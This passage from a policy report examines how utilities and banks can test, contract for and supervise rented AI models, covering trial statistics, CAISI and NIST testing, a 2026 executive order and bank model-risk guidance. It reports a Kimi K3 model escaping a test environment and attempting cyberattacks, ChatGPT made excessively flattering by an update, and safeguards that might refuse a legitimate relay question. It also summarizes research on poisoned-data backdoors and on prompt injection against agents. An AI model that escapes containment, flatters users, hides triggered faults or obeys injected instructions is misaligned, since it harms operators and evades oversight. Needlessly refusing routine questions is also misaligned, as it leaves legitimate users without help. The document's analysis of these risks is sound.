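Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. An operator with a model's weights and powerful enough computers can run its own copy, even in a control room with no internet connection, but it has to settle for a less capable model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, was probably the most capable downloadable model when it came out in June 2026. Its overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. A six-month lag matters little for a program that ranks alarms, although some operators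 would hesitate to use a Chinese model, and CAISI's results on GLM-5.2's safeguards and security were mixed.

Having a model's weights isn't enough to know how it will behave. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 documents planted in the training data were enough to give a model a hidden fault that appeared only when the input contained a particular phrase. An operator that didn't know the phrase could test its copy at length without finding the fault.

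### Why a good score may not carry over

Researchers have measured some of the reasons why a model can do well in the developer's tests and badly in use.

A model can perform much worse when people use it than when it is tested alone. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 members of the public medical scenarios and asked what was wrong and what to do about it. Three language models given the scenarios alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5%, no better than a control group that used any source they liked. Some users left out important symptoms, and some overlooked the right answer among several suggestions. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better. Control-room staff also know more about alarms than the public knows about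 medicine. Still, a hospital or utility could not have predicted the size of that drop from the models' own scores.

Models can also do worse when information arrives in pieces. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues took tasks that models could do from one complete instruction and split the instruction across several messages. Performance fell by an average of 39%, mostly because the models became less consistent. They tended to guess early and stick with the guess. Alarms in a storm also arrive piece by piece, whereas a benchmark question usually contains all the information at once.

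Tools add risks that a test of the model alone cannot reveal. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute (later CAISI) tested an AI agent with tools such as email by hiding malicious instructions in text the agent read. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time, while the best of the new attacks that the testers developed for that model worked 81% of the time. An alarm assistant that reads maintenance notes could face the same kind of attack, and a vendor that reported only the 11% figure would be accurate but misleading.

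Changing the instructions given to a model can be enough to change how it behaves. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages for about 16 hours. Its developer, xAI, said the cause was a change in the code and instructions around the model, not the model itself. Tests of the model alone would have given the same scores before and after the change.

### How many trials a safety claim needs

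Suppose the assistant misses one critical alarm in every 1,000. Its chance of handling n alarms in a row correctly is then 0.999^n. For 100 alarms this is about 90%, so a clean record over 100 alarms is almost worthless as evidence. The chance falls to 5% only after about 3,000 alarms.

In general, if p is the failure rate that the utility wants to rule out, the number of trials without a failure that gives 95% confidence is:

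n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For small values of p, this is close to 3 divided by p. The last column of the table assumes 50 critical alarms a year, as in the earlier example.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Time to collect them in real storms at one utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 6 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 60 years |
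| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 600 years |

"95% confidence" here means that a product at least as bad as the limit would pass no more than 5% of the time. It does not mean that a product that passes has a 95% chance of being safe, because that also depends on the usual quality of products.

The simulator test in the earlier example had 40 storms with five critical alarms each. A perfect score on those 200 alarms would show only that the failure rate was probably below 1.5%, and confirming a limit of 1% would take a perfect score on 60 storms.

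A test that allows no failures also rejects many good products. If the limit is one missed alarm in 1,000, an assistant that misses one in 2,000 is twice as good as required, but it would get through 2,995 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. Even an assistant ten times better than the limit would fail the test about a quarter of the time. The utility can allow one failure if it runs more trials, about 4,700 in this case, but it has to decide this before the test. If it keeps testing until the results look good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

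The formula assumes that the trials are independent, but alarms in the same storm are not. If the assistant misreads the storm, it may get all five alarms wrong. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of trials in each group and r is the correlation between them. With five alarms per storm and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 3, so 3,000 alarms count as 1,000 and support a limit of only about 1 in 330. Replaying one storm a thousand times is even worse, because it shows how consistent the assistant is in that storm and almost nothing about how it will do in the next one.

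The trials also have to be representative of the cases the assistant will meet in use. Recorded storms may not include the dangerous case, because it may never have happened at that utility. The assumption that trials resemble real use fails completely against an attacker, who looks for inputs that fool the assistant, so a clean record over 30,000 ordinary alarms is no evidence about an alarm written to deceive it.

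Computers can run part of such a test quickly. A utility could replay 3,000 recorded alarms through the software overnight, provided engineers had already worked out the right answers. But if staff had to sit through 599 hour-long simulated storms at ten a week, the test would take more than a year. The practical choice is to test the software's ranking thousands of times and the staff's reactions a few dozen times. The utility would then have strong evidence about the software but only weak evidence about the staff, who may be the larger source of error.

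### What an update does to the evidence

Strictly speaking, the count of trials restarts at zero whenever the model is updated. If the developer releases a new version every three months, a year-long test with staff could never be completed on a single version.

Treating the old results as worthless is too harsh in practice, since a small update probably leaves most behavior unchanged. But the utility has no sound way to decide how far to rely on them, because developers rarely explain in detail what they changed. Developers can also misjudge the effects of their own updates. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it had made the chatbot excessively flattering. OpenAI said its standard tests before release had generally looked good. Excessive agreement would be a serious fault in a control room, where the assistant should contradict an employee who has misread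 the screen.

The utility can reuse its test cases after a new version of the model makes the old results out of date. Most of the work is collecting storms and establishing the correct response to each. The utility can then replay the same storms on every new version and look at the cases where it disagrees with the previous one. It should hide some of the storms from the vendor, who may otherwise innocently adjust the product until it does well on those storms but no better on others.

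### Contract terms in place of control

An operator that can't control the model can try to constrain its supplier through the contract. The terms that matter most are a fixed version of the model, notice of changes, the right to re-test, the right to audit, and a way to carry on without the AI.

With a fixed version, the vendor agrees to keep supplying the model that the operator tested. Many developers already let customers choose a dated version instead of the latest one, but they don't keep old versions available forever. In 2025, Anthropic's published policy was to give customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, which is enough time for an overnight replay but not for a year of simulator sessions.

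A service can also change while the model version stays the same. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's computer systems lowered the quality of some of Claude's answers, although the company had not changed the model on purpose. In the worst hour, one fault affected 16% of requests to one version. Anthropic said its own evaluations had not picked up the problem. A contract should therefore require notice of any change to the software or hardware that runs the model. The operator should also run a short daily check, such as 50 old alarms with known answers. This check would miss a rare fault but would probably catch one that affected 16% of answers.

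The notice period has to be longer than the re-test, or the operator will have to accept the new version before seeing any results. The right to re-test should come with a copy of the new version, and the contract should state who pays. Grid security standards already require utilities to control changes to some of their own systems, but a developer can change a model on its own computers without the utility doing anything.

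Audit rights let the operator, or someone it hires, inspect the supplier's records. A vendor might agree to this, but a developer with millions of customers almost certainly won't let a single utility audit it. The developer is more likely to offer a report from an auditor that it chose and paid. That report is useful if it covers the model version and use in question, but often it will cover only how the company protects data.

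The fallback to manual operation depends least on the supplier, and it protects against events outside any supplier's control. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos, cutting off public access to them, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Access returned on July 1. A utility with an excellent contract could still have lost a product built on either model for nearly three weeks.

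Manual operation works only if people can still do the job, and Pendleton and colleagues expect a gradual loss of staff that would make this harder. A clause committing the utility to revert to manual operation is of little use if nobody has ranked alarms by hand for two years. The utility could run one shift a month without the assistant to keep staff in practice and provide a fresh human baseline to compare the assistant with.

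Large customers can get most of these terms. A national bank or a big hospital chain spends enough to negotiate and has lawyers who know what to ask for. A small water utility usually has to accept the supplier's standard contract or do without the product.

Small operators may soon use more AI models without gaining any more power over them. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) describes a program that gives water systems, electricity providers and regional banks access to OpenAI's models for defense against hackers. OpenAI is also working with more than 35 technology and cybersecurity services to build its models into their tools. A utility could therefore depend on one of these models through its security software without having a contract with OpenAI.

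Regulation can change this balance without applying to the developer directly. A vendor can easily refuse to give one rural cooperative a notice period. But if a regulator barred every utility in the country from using an alarm assistant without a notice period, the vendor would have to offer one or leave the market. Some vendors might leave, particularly in sectors where customers are small and poor.

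### The government's own tests

CAISI has access that operators lack. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before and after release. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, which helps testers find the models' most dangerous abilities. But a utility buys the version with the safeguards on, and safeguards can also cause failures. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to disable a relay because the question resembles one a saboteur might ask.

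The published evaluations mostly concern Chinese models with downloadable weights. In November 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking on cyber skills, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics. In July 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested the next major version, Kimi K3, as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes. The institutes found that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own when given instructions and initial access, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The leading US models achieved the most serious type of break-in on 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 on none. One of the tests had no active defenders, so it was easier than a real attack.

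For a water utility, these results are more useful as a warning about attackers than as a guide to buying software. Many small utilities run the kind of weakly defended network that Kimi K3 could attack. The results don't help a utility judge whether a model will answer questions about chlorine correctly.

They may matter more to an operator that wants to test a downloaded model itself. Khanna (2026), a letter from the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna to the commerce secretary, quotes the finding that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks during the evaluation. It adds that in August the model escaped from another organization's test environment and reached the open internet. A utility should therefore test an AI agent on computers with no connection to its plant.

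Even these limited public results have been cut back. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Commerce Department took down a web page about the testing agreements in May 2026, and that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarizing a Wall Street Journal report, says Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally.

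The ban was evidently incomplete at first, because assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 appeared in July. Perhaps officials made an exception for Chinese models. By November, the center had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. It had a new name (the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

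Some Republicans objected too. Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, asking them to let CAISI publish as much as possible (Budd, 2026). He pointed out that CAISI's findings on security weaknesses in the Chinese DeepSeek models helped businesses choosing an AI product. This is the strongest practical argument for publication, since a business can't act on a weakness that only the government knows about.

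NIST may fill part of the gap. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported in July that the agency would use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen, so these grades are harder to inflate than ordinary benchmark scores. How useful the grades are for infrastructure will depend largely on whether the areas come to include tasks such as reading alarm logs.

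### The June 2026 order and its unpublished framework

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House's executive order on testing before release, was signed on June 2. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to develop a classified way to measure how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. The director of the NSA then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

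The order also called for a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". The government helps choose those partners. One purpose of early access is to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A bank or grid operator that became a trusted partner could look for weaknesses in its own systems before attackers had the same model.

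Officials finished the framework in early August but decided not to publish it. Only participating companies will get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers only closed models, whose weights can't be downloaded, and doesn't clearly define which risks bring a model within its scope. Officials encouraged companies to submit nearly final models, which makes the tests more relevant to what customers will use but leaves little time to fix serious problems.

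In early November the administration refused to release key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Some secrecy is defensible, because a published test of hacking ability could guide attackers, and developers could train their models to score low on it. But neither reason explains why the government can't publish the rules for choosing trusted partners.

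There is disagreement about how voluntary the framework is. The order states that it does not authorize a licensing requirement, but Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that licensing now exists anyway. Ten days after the order, the government forced Anthropic's models off the market, and two weeks after that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner (2026) noted in October, in *The Many Open Questions*, that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it. His account of the pressure on developers is convincing. But the government can delay a model without learning whether it is reliable, because the tests in the order measure cyber ability.

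### Who receives the results

No published rule requires the government to pass its test results to SRMAs or operators. The order provides for sharing the classified assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", a phrase that leaves out the utilities, banks and hospitals that use the models.

CISA and the Treasury, the SRMA for finance, help run the testing. The order does not name the Department of Energy, the EPA or the Department of Health and Human Services, although it allows for coordination with other agencies. Staff from across government can also take part in CAISI's evaluations through the TRAINS Taskforce. When CAISI's predecessor set up the taskforce in November 2024, its members included the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health, but not the EPA. The taskforce deals with national security, so even a member agency would learn more about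 weapons and hacking than about errors in discharge summaries.

The order does give operators some help. According to CyberScoop, it created a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which the Treasury manages, to collect reports of software vulnerabilities and set priorities for fixing them. S&P Global describes Gold Eagle as a channel between infrastructure operators, the government and AI companies. The order also tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for cybersecurity. A utility might therefore learn from the government that its billing software has a vulnerability, and get a model to help find others, without learning how that model performed in the government's own tests.

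The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centers as independent assessors, because they have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. This would make the classified results more trustworthy, but operators would still not see them. The paper also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, which would cost very little and let a grid operator judge whether it was worth applying.

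An agency could help operators without revealing secrets about hacking by publishing which exact version of a model it tested, when it tested it, and whether it found a problem that customers need to guard against. A utility could then at least check whether the government had tested the model used in its control room or an earlier one with the same name.

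## Finance: from 230 control objectives to bank examinations

Finance has gone further than any other sector in turning NIST's framework into terms a company can apply. It had an advantage because bank supervisors have published advice on checking computer models since the 1990s and send examiners to see how banks use them. In February 2026 the sector got its own version of the framework, with 230 control objectives, and that autumn state and federal supervisors published guides for examiners. But the main federal guidance on models now leaves out large language models, and outsiders can't easily tell what examiners do with the rest.

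### The Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework

The U.S. Treasury Department released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework on February 19, 2026. Its *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* credits a committee of financial regulators and an AI group within the industry's sector coordinating council. More than 100 financial companies and trade associations took part, from credit unions to multinational banks, and NIST helped, according to KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026). KPMG, a consulting firm, also contributed. The Cyber Risk Institute, a nonprofit coalition of financial companies and trade associations, publishes the framework for free.

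Adopting the framework is voluntary (Illinois Lawyer Now, 2026). The Treasury released it as a lead agency, a role in which it can advise banks but not punish them as a regulator could. Some accounts overstate the framework's authority, such as FTI Consulting's *Banking's AI Rulebook* (2026), which calls it a "new regulatory sheriff". Industry authorship probably made the framework more practical, since the authors know what records a bank keeps, but it also gave companies a chance to write objectives they already met.

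The framework has four parts. A questionnaire sorts companies by how much they use AI, a matrix lists the control objectives, and a guidebook explains how to use both. The fourth part, a reference guide with examples of evidence, is more than 400 pages long, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*. The Treasury released a glossary of AI terms at the same time and planned six resources in all, ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported.

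### Sorting companies by stage of adoption

The questionnaire puts each company in one of four stages. The descriptions below condense KPMG's, and the numbers of objectives come from FTI Consulting.

| Stage | How the company uses AI | Control objectives that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Not in critical functions or business decisions | 21 |
| Minimal | For non-critical tasks that don't face customers or involve sensitive data | 126 |
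| Evolving | To drive some outcomes, but not critical business decisions | 193 |
| Embedded | To make autonomous decisions in critical functions, with sensitive data | 230 |

A company starts with the most advanced stage and reads six statements, which cover the business impact of its AI, governance, how it deploys AI, its use of other companies' AI, its goals, and the sensitivity of its data. The company belongs in that stage if any statement is true, and otherwise moves down to the next. The method errs on the side of more controls, because a single true statement can put a company in the top stage.

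The answers can still be a matter of opinion. FTI Consulting imagines a medium-sized bank that uses a chatbot to direct customers to the right help desk and gives all its employees a ChatGPT subscription. FTI thinks the bank could reasonably rate itself Minimal but would be safer choosing Evolving, which adds 67 objectives. Under KPMG's description, a customer-facing chatbot may already rule out Minimal. Employees' use of ChatGPT is harder to judge. If some of them paste loan applications into it, the bank is handling sensitive data with AI, whether or not its managers know.

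FTI also points out that a company needs a list of its AI systems to answer the questionnaire, but making that list is one of the tasks in the framework. In practice, a bank would have to make a rough list first and correct its stage later.

A more basic weakness is that the questionnaire assigns one stage to the whole company, although the danger depends on how the company uses AI in each case. A bank that uses AI only to approve small loans may have to consider all 230 objectives, including many that have little to do with such loans, while a bank with a dozen careless, unreported uses might consider only 126.

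Even 126 objectives are a lot for a small bank. If each one took an employee two days to carry out and document, the work would take 252 days, or about a working year. A large bank could spread the same work across its legal, technology and risk departments, and probably does much of it already.

### From NIST's text to evidence

A control objective states what a safeguard must achieve, in a form an auditor can check against evidence. The 230 objectives follow NIST's four functions and its subcategories, usually with three to five objectives for each subcategory. Govern has 81 objectives, map 47, measure 59 and manage 43. KPMG reports that the reference guide offers five sample controls and four examples of evidence for each objective. That makes 1,150 controls and 920 examples of evidence, all of them illustrative, not required.

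Suppose a bank rents a language model to review alerts about suspicious payments. Older software raises 5,000 alerts a week. The model reads each customer's history and recommends closing the alert or passing it to an investigator. The table traces three objectives on outside suppliers and testing from NIST's text to evidence this bank might show. The evidence in the last column is invented.

| NIST subcategory | Financial control objective | Evidence the bank might show |
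|---|---|---|
| Govern 6.1: have policies on AI risks from other companies | GV-6.1.1: have a process for choosing outside AI, with criteria that cover security, privacy, due diligence and contracts | A scored comparison of three suppliers and the signed contract |
| Measure 2.4: monitor how the system behaves in use | MS-2.4.1: monitor performance in production | A weekly log of alerts that staff checked again, with the errors they found |
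| Manage 3.1: regularly monitor risks and benefits from outside resources | MG-3.1.5: monitor the risks of outside AI, including whether suppliers keep to their contracts | The supplier's notices of model changes, matched against the dates when the bank's results shifted |

The first objective clearly improves on NIST's wording because it calls for a scored comparison of suppliers, whereas a bank can have a supplier policy without ever comparing two of them. NIST's generative AI profile goes further and suggests contract clauses that let a customer evaluate the supplier's processes (reproduced in myctrl.tools' *GV-6.1-006*). Suppliers may refuse. NIST usefully advises keeping track of suppliers that hamper the mapping of risks and treating this as a sign of higher risk (reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MAP-4.2*).

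The bank could still meet GV-6.1.1 and MS-2.4.1 with a poor model, because neither objective sets a minimum standard for the model's performance. MG-3.1.5 is perhaps the most useful of the three for a rented model, because it gives the bank a reason to check whether the supplier warned it before each update, as the contract requires. If the model's recommendations changed on a Tuesday and the notice arrived on Friday, the bank has found a breach it can raise with the supplier.

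The framework does best on duties and evidence, two of the seven matters that must be settled before a requirement is enforceable. Its objectives specify which company has to act, and the reference guide shows what proof might look like. The framework leaves the threshold to each company, as NIST did, and has no means of enforcement.

Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, expects examiners to enforce the framework by going through the objectives and asking who owns each control, which system enforces it, what evidence shows that it works, and how the bank tests its dependence on suppliers. The firm also expects examiners to give more weight to system logs than to written policies. ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026) calls the framework "soft law" and expects it to become a reference in examinations, audits and contract negotiations. These predictions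 are plausible, but consultants and law firms that sell help with a framework have a commercial interest in predicting that examiners will use it.

### Model risk management and effective challenge

Examiners already had guidance on model risk management, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011. Model risk is the danger of losing money or making bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve called the guidance SR 11-7, after its series of supervision and regulation letters. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017.

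The guidance relies on validation, meaning a review of whether the model works as its owners think it does. A validator does three things. Take a model that a bank has built to predict which of its business borrowers will default within a year:

1. **Conceptual soundness.** The validator reads the design and examines the data behind it. If the bank built the model on loans from years with low interest rates, it may not work when rates are high.
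2. **Outcomes analysis.** The validator compares predictions with what happened. Suppose the model gave each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, so the bank expected 200 defaults, but 320 occurred. If defaults were independent, chance alone would rarely move the total by more than about 30, so either the model is wrong or something such as a recession hit many borrowers at once.
3. **Ongoing monitoring.** The bank keeps checking after the model goes into use, because customers, products and markets change.

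Validation works only if the validator can reject a model. Supervisors call this "effective challenge", and it requires validators with enough expertise to find the faults, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. A junior analyst who reports to the model's designer might find a serious fault but be unable to get it fixed.

This is close to NIST's Measure 1.3, which recommends assessors who did not build the system. The banking version is stronger because it also requires those assessors to have influence. It also has an advantage over most AI guidance because large banks have had years to hire and train people to do this work.

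### Why a rented language model fits badly

All three parts of validation, especially the first, become harder when the model is a language model that belongs to someone else. A validator can read the equation in a loan-default model and ask why a borrower's cash reserves count for so much. The bank that rents a language model for its alerts receives no equation, training data or list of assumptions. Even with the model's weights, nobody could find the reason for a recommendation by reading them, as they could with a short formula.

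Outcomes analysis depends on learning the right answer later. A bank eventually learns whether a loan defaulted, but when the model recommends closing an alert, the bank usually never finds out whether the customer was laundering money. Investigators therefore have to supply the answers by reviewing a random sample of closed alerts without seeing what the model recommended.

That test needs no access to the model. Suppose the bank closes 4,000 of its 5,000 alerts each week on the model's advice. If investigators review 299 of the closed alerts and agree with every closure, the bank can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 are wrong, by the same arithmetic used for the alarm assistant. But up to 40 customers a week could still escape investigation. The sample would also look clean if the investigators made the same mistakes as the model, which they might.

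Effective challenge is also limited because the bank's experts, even if skilled and independent, have no authority over the developer. They can rewrite the model's instructions, limit what it does, or replace it, but they can't make the developer retrain it. This matters less if the bank can switch suppliers quickly, and much more if the model is built into a product that the bank's investigators use every day.

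So model risk management is still useful for language models, but the emphasis has to shift from understanding the design to testing the results. Supervisors had already accepted part of this for models that banks buy from vendors. Their 2026 guidance says that banks might not receive a vendor's code, data or methodology, but that the principles still apply. It also allows banks to compare a model with others when reviewing its theory is impractical. These ideas would suit language models fairly well, but the supervisors did not apply them there.

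### SR 26-2 and the exclusion of generative AI

On April 17, 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter and looser document, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). It keeps validation and effective challenge but excludes generative AI and agentic AI (models that take actions as well as produce text) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers other kinds of AI, such as a machine-learning program that scores loan applicants.

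The exclusion is in a footnote, which adds that a bank's own risk management should guide how it controls tools the guidance doesn't cover. The bank with the alert reviewer therefore still has to manage the risk, but the guidance gives it no method for doing so. The financial framework listed SR 11-7 among its references, and that reference went out of date two months after the framework's release.

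Even for the models it covers, SR 26-2 has less force than supervisory guidance usually does. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and state that they won't criticize a bank merely for not complying. In another footnote, they say they may still act against unsafe practices or violations of law that result from poor management of models. An examiner who finds an unvalidated model therefore has to show that it endangers the bank or breaks a law, rather than just cite the guidance.

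The boundary between covered and excluded models will be awkward to apply. Suppose a language model extracts 20 figures from a company's accounts, and a conventional model then uses them to predict default. SR 26-2 covers only the second model, yet a wrong figure from the first would distort the prediction. The guidance treats the quality of inputs as part of a model's risk, so a careful validator would check the extracted figures anyway, but a less careful one could check only the second model.

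The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request asks banks and others for evidence before an agency decides what to do. By early December, nearly eight months later, it was unclear whether the agencies had issued it.

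### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC was the first agency to act on its own, issuing *Super Intelligence: Supervisory Framework* on November 4, 2026. This guide for OCC examiners applies mainly to the generative and agentic AI that SR 26-2 leaves out. Its 16 components cover subjects such as governance, privacy, testing and vendors. The OCC says it prepared the guide with AI's help and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

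The OCC framework's legal status is deliberately weak. It sets no expectations for banks and contains no enforceable standards, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Examiners "may" use it to spot issues specific to AI. Banks will surely read it anyway, because it shows what their examiners might ask. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes it to clients as offering insight into examiners' thinking.

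Unlike the industry questionnaire, the OCC's approach assigns a risk tier to each use of AI rather than to the whole bank. The tier depends on the consequences of the use, not its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Other factors include whether the bank can reverse a decision, how much the AI does without a person, how sensitive the data are, and what other systems depend on it. The tiers are illustrative, so a bank can define its own.

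These factors are better guides than the model's name, as the alert reviewer example illustrates. An investigator can overrule the reviewer as long as it only makes recommendations. If the bank later lets it close alerts on its own, the use should move to a higher tier, even though the model and its test scores are the same.

**Human oversight.** The OCC distinguishes between a person who approves each output before the bank acts on it ("in the loop") and a person who watches the system and can step in ("on the loop"). It suggests choosing between them partly by volume. One employee working 40 hours a week would have less than 30 seconds for each of the 5,000 alerts, which is too short for a proper review. At six minutes each, the bank would need about 13 people. A bank that claims to have a human in the loop should therefore be able to say how long that person spends on each case.

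**Model risk.** The OCC partly restores what SR 26-2 took away. It says that some principles of model risk management, including validation and monitoring, may be instructive for AI. Banks can adapt how often they do this work, how much they do and how independent it is. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the adaptation may depend on the possible consequences, how fast the model changes, its randomness, and whether the bank relies on an outside or continuously updated model. These are the right features to consider, but they don't settle whether a bank should test more or less. If a model changes every month, a bank could conclude that it needs testing every month, or that testing it thoroughly is pointless.

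The range and rigor of testing depend on how material the use is. The OCC also suggests that banks monitor both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. This is sound advice, but the OCC doesn't specify how many cases a bank needs to check before it can claim that a failure is rare.

**Vendors.** The OCC groups vendor risk with testing, documentation and internal audit under assurance, meaning evidence that controls keep working. This suggests that an examiner could sensibly ask what evidence a bank has about a vendor's model beyond the vendor's word. If the bank has none, the examiner may be able to approach the vendor directly, because banking agencies have some power over companies that serve banks. But the bank could hardly rely on that, because the framework creates no duty for vendors.

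### The state examiners' guide

Seven weeks before the OCC, state supervisors published their own guide through the Conference of State Bank Supervisors. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the guide contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks by number, but the four largest banks have national charters and answer to the OCC.

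Both guides use risk tiers and leave the choice to examiners. The state guide seems closer to what happens on the day of a visit. A list of documents to have ready is more useful to a small bank than a description of how AI may affect 16 areas of control. The state guide also reaches many banks far below the $30 billion at which SR 26-2 becomes most relevant.

A common list could also partly offset small banks' weak bargaining power. If hundreds of banks ask the same few suppliers for the same documents, the suppliers may find it easier to prepare them once than to refuse every bank.

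### Gap or flexibility

American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, argues that the April guidance leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about AI themselves, especially about agents. It cites a report that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies leave large gaps in coverage. The growth figure is less alarming than it looks because ChatGPT came out only in late 2022, so almost any number of lawsuits in 2025 would be a huge increase on 2021. The figure also doesn't show how many of the suits involved banks or a failure that validation would have caught.

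The critics have a stronger case about priorities. The guidance gives detailed advice on a model for predicting defaults that a bank has used for 20 years, but only a footnote on an agent that could move customers' money. Supervisors usually focus most on the newest risks, because banks have the least experience with them.

By contrast, Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, thinks bank examiners can manage without new rules. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), he argues that they already have some tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. A bank must operate safely and soundly whatever technology it uses, and it must report suspicious payments whether a person or a model reviews the alert.

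The exclusion also makes technical sense, because applying the old standard literally would have required banks to show the conceptual soundness of models whose design they cannot see. Some banks would have given up useful products, and others would have written long documents claiming an understanding that nobody had. Guidance that the OCC can revise regularly, as it intends to do with its framework, is safer than a standard that is wrong from the start.

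On balance, the exclusion was reasonable for the review of a model's design but too broad for the other controls. Supervisors could have kept independent testing, monitoring and effective challenge for generative AI, since a bank can sample closed alerts without knowing how the model works internally. The OCC's framework moves in that direction, but it covers only the banks the OCC supervises, and only as something an examiner may consider. Still, the practical loss is smaller than critics suggest. Supervisors wouldn't have criticized a bank just for ignoring SR 26-2, so including language models would have given banks guidance on method more than a new obligation.

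### What examiners do with it

Whether any of this changes how banks test AI depends on what examiners can criticize. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC adopted new standards for supervisory warnings and enforcement actions. The agencies said the standards would focus examiners on material financial risks "rather than process and documentation concerns", according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*.

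This is awkward for the financial framework, because most of what it produces is process and documentation. Suppose an examiner finds that a bank never tested its alert reviewer before using it. If nothing has gone wrong yet, the missing test may look like a concern about process. If the model has already missed a large laundering scheme, the risk is plainly material, but the examination has come too late to prevent the failure. Supporters of the change can reply that examiners used to spend too much time on paperwork, and that a bank with perfect records may still have a bad model. That may be true, but a test result is also a document, and the new standards will work well only if examiners treat a missing one as a sign of financial risk when the model's use is important enough.

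Lowenstein Sandler predicted that examinations would be built around the 230 objectives, but the August standards make that less likely at the OCC and the FDIC. The firm had also noted that federal oversight might become less aggressive and that state regulators look to documents like the one containing these objectives for emerging best practices. State examiners have their own guide and don't follow the OCC's standards, so they may be the ones who ask for evidence.

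There is no public evidence yet that examiners have used the framework or either guide to make a bank change how it tests AI. Examination reports are confidential, and the OCC's document was only a month old in early December 2026, so this lack of evidence proves little. Supervisors could fill the gap without naming banks by publishing how many examinations covered a language model, how many of the banks involved had tested the model on their own cases, and how many had received any test results from its supplier.

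## Energy: test facilities and grid security standards

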